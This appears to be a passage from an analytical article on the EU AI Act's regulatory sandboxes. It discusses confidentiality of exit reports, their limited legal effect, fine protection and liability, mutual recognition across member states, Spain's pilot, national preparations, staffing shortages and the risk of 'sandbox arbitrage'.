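A firm in a sandbox may have to show the authority its source code, training data and weaknesses. It will be less open if competitors might read about them. But recital 4 of the regulation requires sandbox results to be shared widely, and with good reason, since other companies should benefit from advice the public pays for.

Article 57(8) of the AI Act allows publication of an exit report only if both the participant and the authority explicitly agree. The Commission and the AI Board also need the participant's agreement to see it. Article 6(5) of the draft partly followed this rule by making publication depend on the participant's consent. But Article 6(6) allowed the authority to publish non-confidential "key findings" from the report, and did not mention consent. It also presumed that information could be disclosed unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential.

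Participants mark confidential information when they write the plan, before they have any results. So the Porto start-up could protect a description of its model in December, but not a weakness that it discovers in April, unless the authority agrees to update the plan. The EDPS asked whether the power to publish key findings applied only when a participant had refused to publish the full report.

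The adopted recitals do not answer this question or mention the presumption. Recital 12 restates authorities' duty to respect Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. An implementing act cannot remove that protection, so an unmarked trade secret should remain confidential. The presumption would matter more for information that is embarrassing or commercially useful but not legally secret.

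An authority can often avoid the conflict by publishing the legal answer without the product details. For example, it could explain when software that sorts job applications qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk class, without describing how this start-up's model works. Readers may still guess which company is involved if the sandbox has only one recruitment project. Participants can reduce that risk by asking for a clause in the plan that lets them review findings before publication.

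Regulators can share information with each other even when it is kept confidential from the public. Under Article 7(2) of the draft, if a market surveillance authority investigates the product after launch, the sandbox authority must answer its requests for further information. An enforcement officer may therefore later learn about a problem that a firm disclosed in the sandbox. The record will help the firm if it fixed the problem, but could be damaging if it launched the product without fixing it.

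### The legal effect of the documents

Leaving the sandbox does not give a provider approval to sell, and under recital 20 it gives no presumption of conformity either. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, but a provider with an exit report still has to demonstrate compliance. Neither document can replace the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that its high-risk system meets the requirements.

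Under Article 57(7), notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". For example, a notified body could accept a well-documented robustness test from the sandbox instead of asking for a new one, but it could also repeat the test if the company has since changed the model. The Act does not define "a reasonable extent", so a company cannot demand a particular saving in time or money.

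The benefit depends on the product. Many medical devices need an assessment by a notified body, so a faster procedure could allow an earlier launch. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body. Providers of recruitment software carry out the assessment themselves, so there is no outside procedure to speed up. For the Porto start-up, the documents are mainly useful as evidence in case a market surveillance authority or a customer questions its compliance.

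### Fines and liability

Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects participants from fines only if they keep to the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. A participant that makes an honest mistake on the authority's advice should therefore not be fined, but one that hides test results or ignores a warning loses the protection.

The protection covers only fines. The authority can still order changes or stop a test. Article 57(12) also does not mention sales after a company leaves the sandbox, so the company should not count on immunity for a product it has launched, even if it followed the sandbox guidance.

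The same protection can extend to other laws if the authorities responsible for them were actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. This may be more valuable than the protection under the AI Act. Few of the Act's duties apply before launch, but the GDPR applies as soon as a developer uses personal data, and its fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A data protection authority that only receives a copy of the plan has probably not been "actively involved", so the start-up should ask for its advice in writing and keep the answer.

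Liability for damage continues throughout the sandbox. If the software wrongly ranks an applicant last during a real-world test and the employer rejects her, she can still claim compensation under discrimination law. The start-up and the employer should agree before the test who would pay such a claim, and check that their insurance covers it.

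## Can the rules make sandboxes consistent and useful across 27 countries?

The common rules should make application forms, selection criteria and exit documents similar across the EU. They do much less to ensure that authorities have enough specialists or interpret the AI Act in the same way. Evidence from practice is also limited, since only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

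### What mutual recognition guarantees

Article 58 of the AI Act requires uniform procedures and equal legal effects, but also as much flexibility as possible for national authorities. These aims are fairly easy to reconcile for paperwork, because two authorities can use the same form and still choose their own staff, priority sectors and testing facilities, but they are harder to reconcile for legal interpretation.

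Suppose the Porto start-up leaves Portugal's sandbox with an exit report in which the authority concludes that the start-up's software for sorting job applications is exempt from the high-risk class. The company then sells the software in Germany, where the market surveillance authority disagrees. Article 58(2)(g) requires participation to be "mutually and uniformly recognised" across the Union, so the German authority must give the Portuguese report the same weight as one from a German sandbox. But no exit report gives a presumption of conformity, so neither report would bind the German authority, and the start-up does not have a ruling valid in all 27 countries.

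This gap is central to the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern's criticism in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Ahern warned that national sandboxes could give conflicting answers on core compliance questions and so undermine a uniform reading of the Act. A sandbox's advice could also conflict with the harmonised standards, which were still unfinished when Ahern wrote. A company would then have good reason to follow the standards, because only they bring a presumption of conformity. Czechia may avoid some of these conflicts, because it has asked its national standards agency to create its sandbox.

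### Templates, reports and a shared platform

The AI Board, in which the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, can adopt templates and guidance for sandboxes. Under recital 13 of the regulation, in the text on Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), authorities should apply the available templates and may adjust them only in clearly defined cases, where this is strictly necessary and justified by the needs of a particular sandbox. Any adjustment should keep the process simple and add no administrative burden. An authority with a health care sandbox could probably add questions about clinical data, but it could not rewrite the form just because its staff prefer their own.

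The recital is strict, but it is not binding in itself. It also helps only once the Board has adopted the relevant template, so an authority that opens its sandbox earlier has to write its own documents. The Board can update the templates as authorities gain experience with them.

Even with a complete set of shared templates, authorities could fill them in with very different levels of detail. One might describe a discrimination test in ten pages, with the data and the error rates, while another might write only that the participant carried out a test. A notified body could rely on the first report but would learn almost nothing from the second.

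Authorities can find such differences by comparing their work. They must send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, covering best practices, incidents and lessons learned. The Regulatory Review notes that supporters see this as one of the main benefits of sandboxes, because the reports could inform later changes to the rules. However, under Article 57(16) of the Act, the first report is due only a year after a sandbox opens. If Portugal opened its sandbox on 2 August 2027, it would first report in August 2028, eight months after the high-risk requirements start to apply to recruitment software. Authorities that want to agree on an interpretation before then will have to do so through the AI Board, which is also tasked with helping them share information.

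The Commission's planned single interface, which should also let companies contact the authorities, could work faster. Ahern suggested that publishing exit reports centrally would also help authorities learn from each other. A Finnish authority with a question about recruitment software could then read the Portuguese authority's answer before giving its own. But the collection will have gaps, because an exit report can be published only if the participant consents, and companies with embarrassing results are the least likely to do so.

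Recital 23 adds an evaluation of the sandboxes by the AI Board and the Commission, which may ask an independent body to carry it out. The evaluation should cover the sandboxes' impact, processes and governance. The recital sets no date or measures of success.

### Joint sandboxes and the AI Office's sandbox

A joint sandbox could help with staffing and consistency. Three small countries could share one team of specialists, and companies from all three would get the same answer to the same question. Recital 6 encourages countries to set up joint sandboxes through a framework agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding.

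Countries have shown little interest in joint sandboxes so far. In mid-2025, Ahern found no sign that any of them was pursuing one, and few encouraging precedents among financial technology (fintech) sandboxes. Countries sharing a sandbox would have to agree on who pays, which authority supervises a given project, and where a rejected applicant can appeal. A government that has to open a sandbox by August 2027 may find it quicker to build a small one of its own.

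The Brussels Times reported that the Council's recommendation of 4 December 2026 on regulatory sandboxes in general also encourages cross-border projects, with agreements on how authorities divide responsibilities. The version proposed in September was non-binding, according to *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026). The Commission's press release, in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), limited it to "areas not yet covered by EU legislation". If the adopted version kept that scope, it would not apply to AI Act sandboxes, though countries could borrow its ideas for their own joint agreements.

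The AI Office can avoid national differences for some systems. Article 57(3a), which the Digital Omnibus on AI added to the Act, allows it to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those built on the provider's own general-purpose model. A company that sells a recruitment assistant built on its own model could therefore get advice from the body that will later enforce the Act against it. The Porto start-up, by contrast, may get advice in Portugal and face enforcement in Germany.

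The AI Office does not have to open this sandbox, but if it does, it must work closely with national authorities. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the law firm CMS expected the sandbox to operate from 2028. The regulation's recitals give no date. If the sandbox opens in 2028, that will be too late for providers who want help before the requirements for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027, though they could still use it for later products.

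### What countries have done so far

Spain is well ahead of the other member states. It planned a pilot with the European Commission in 2022, issued a royal decree on it in 2023 and set up a sandbox within its new AI supervisory agency, AESIA. The data protection agency and the agency for medicines and medical devices also take part, so a company can deal with several regulators in one project.

Ahern describes how the pilot worked. Spain accepted applications for high-risk systems from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and gave the degree of innovation or technical complexity a weight of 20% in the selection. It received 44 applications and chose 12 projects, a little over a quarter. Testing opened on 3 April 2025. The organisers wanted a wide range of systems, to learn about as many sectors as possible. They selected, among others:

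- a tool for credit ratings and a system that transcribes emergency communications;
- a digital age check and a facial recognition system;
- software that compares job applications with the requirements of a post, and a system that matches freelancers with projects;
- an early warning system for incidents in crowds, and a cybersecurity system for electricity distribution;
- a telephone system for monitoring patients.

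Spain also planned to turn the work into technical guides for companies outside the sandbox. AESIA drew on this first experience in the guidelines on complying with the AI Act that it published in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. These guidelines matter for judging whether sandboxes are worth the cost. Twelve projects are very few compared with the number of companies the Act affects, so most of the benefit has to come from what the authority passes on to everyone else.

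The pilot shows that a national authority can attract applicants, supervise a varied group of projects and publish guidance within about a year. It cannot yet show that participants comply better or reach the market sooner than similar companies, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

#### The other member states

Ahern also surveyed the other countries' preparations as of June 2025, using public information:

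| Status in June 2025 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox running | 1 | Spain |
| Preparations under way | 5 | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intention declared | 4 | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | 16 | Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Estonia, Portugal, Malta, Cyprus, Slovakia, Slovenia, Romania, Bulgaria |

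The figures add up to 26 because Greece is missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service still relied on this survey in April 2026, and the figure of one working sandbox had not changed by May. But sources differ on what to count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, probably because Denmark's data protection authority already ran one on AI and the GDPR. That sandbox is related to the AI Act's scheme but does not necessarily meet its requirements.

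The 16 countries without detailed public plans may still have been preparing. Germany is one of them, but the Bundesnetzagentur has since taken part in a pilot that simulated a sandbox and in EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries prepare. According to EUSAiR's call for participants, providers and regulators in its pilots tested real cases against the AI Act from October 2025 to April 2026, with support from the AI Office. Recital 6 of the regulation encourages such pilots even before a country has formally appointed its competent authority. The pilots let staff practise on real products while the national law is still going through parliament.

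The countries are also putting very different bodies in charge of their sandboxes, and these bodies will start with different skills. Finland chose its transport and communications agency, while Latvia planned to put the sandbox under a national AI centre. A communications regulator knows how to supervise companies but may have nobody who can assess a medical device, and a new AI centre may have technical staff with little experience of enforcement.

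### Can every country staff a sandbox?

A sandbox needs people who understand machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights, and who can apply all three to one product. Ahern doubts that every member state can find them, and points out that fintech sandboxes have already proved very demanding on staff even though they cover a narrower field. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that member states must give their authorities enough resources but each decides how much is enough, so some sandboxes will be much better equipped than others.

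The regulation mostly helps authorities cope with a shortage of staff. They may limit the number of participants to what they can handle, focus temporarily on a few sectors, and send participants to outside testing facilities. These measures are sensible for a small authority, but they do not fund more staff, and a country that uses all of them may end up with a sandbox that only a handful of companies can enter.

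Ahern proposes that companies use national helpdesks to settle whether their system is high-risk before they apply, so that only high-risk systems take up places. This would work well for simple cases, but a borderline case such as the Porto start-up's may need weeks of discussion and a look at how the software behaves, which a helpdesk can't provide. Such cases also involve the kind of legal uncertainty that recital 3 puts at the centre of the scheme. Helpdesks could refer them to the sandbox.

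The postponed deadline partly addresses the criticism about time. In April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service warned that countries had to design their sandboxes and train staff without knowing the common rules. Countries now have those rules and almost nine months to apply them. That is enough for a country that already has a competent authority and has run a pilot, but one that still has to pass a law, appoint an authority and recruit specialists could easily miss the new deadline too.

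Countries that started early have a smaller problem. Ahern expected that some might have to backtrack once the common rules were final. Spain can probably keep its selection method, because the December 2025 draft listed criteria without fixing their weights, but it may have to replace its forms with the AI Board's templates.

### Could companies pick the most lenient sandbox?

Ahern and the European Parliamentary Research Service warn that providers may look for the least demanding sandbox, a practice Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The draft's eligibility tests allow this because a company may apply in any member state. The common criteria and templates reduce the differences between sandboxes, but one authority can still ask tougher questions than another.

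The weak legal effect of the exit documents is a better safeguard, because a lenient authority cannot grant approval. If a maker of medical software leaves an easy sandbox with a thin exit report, its notified body will ask for the missing tests, and the company will have gained little.

This works less well for recruitment software and most other Annex III systems, whose providers carry out their own conformity assessment, so no outside body reads the exit report before launch. A provider can tell employers that it tested the product with a regulator, and few employers will know how thorough the regulator was. The Regulatory Review reports that critics of the UK's fintech sandbox similarly accuse it of creating a façade of regulatory legitimacy. Market surveillance authorities can correct a false impression later, but by then employers may have used the software on thousands of applicants.

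Such differences could arise without any intention to be lenient, as in Luxembourg. Ahern quotes a description of the country's planned sandbox as providing "an assurance of compliance" while leaving certification to notified bodies. A customer could easily mistake that assurance for an approval, which recital 20 of the regulation rules out. If Luxembourg uses the phrase, it should state in each exit report which requirements it examined and what evidence it saw.

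Companies can also have good reasons to choose a foreign sandbox. One authority may know more about medical imaging, answer faster, or offer a single contact person for several regulators, as Luxembourg plans to. Ahern accepts that some competition between sandboxes may be healthy. The AI Board could check whether a sandbox attracts companies through good service or low standards by comparing exit reports on similar products, if participants agree to let it see them.

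### Will companies want to take part?

Participation is voluntary, and companies have other ways to prepare for the Act. They can follow harmonised standards once these exist, ask a helpdesk, test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, or pay a private firm for testing. Advisers told Ahern that large companies with good lawyers may skip the sandbox because it could prolong the process and duplicate their work. Small companies have more to gain from free advice, but The Regulatory Review reports that sceptics doubt these companies have the legal expertise to apply and keep up with the supervision.

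A company also takes risks by entering a sandbox. It has to show its weaknesses to an authority that may suspend the project and report the suspension to the AI Office. It also stays liable for damage during testing, which Ahern sees as a deterrent. Ahern suggested requiring participants to carry insurance to compensate people harmed by testing. The adopted recitals do not mention insurance, so participants and their partners will have to arrange it themselves.

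Spain promised applicants "a strict regime of permanent confidentiality" and received almost four for each place, which suggests that these risks do not deter everyone. But this was one call in one country, and the novelty of the first AI Act sandbox may have attracted some applicants. Demand could fall when 27 countries offer places, or rise when the high-risk requirements are about to apply.

Supporters also point to the UK's fintech sandbox, whose participants raised significantly more capital after entry than comparable firms, as The Regulatory Review notes. Investors may likewise value an AI start-up more highly if a regulator's advice makes its legal position clearer. The comparison has limits, because the UK regulator could waive some of its own rules, and raising money is weak evidence that a product is safe. Ahern finds little empirical research on how well sandboxes work.

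Giving companies a presumption of conformity when they leave a sandbox could attract more of them. Ahern cites such a proposal by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, and notes that it could prevent duplicated work. Only the legislators could make this change, and it would make differences between sandboxes far more serious. Others can currently disregard a careless authority's report, but with a presumption of conformity, that authority's mistakes would help a product onto the market in all 27 countries. Companies would also have a much stronger reason to look for the most lenient sandbox.
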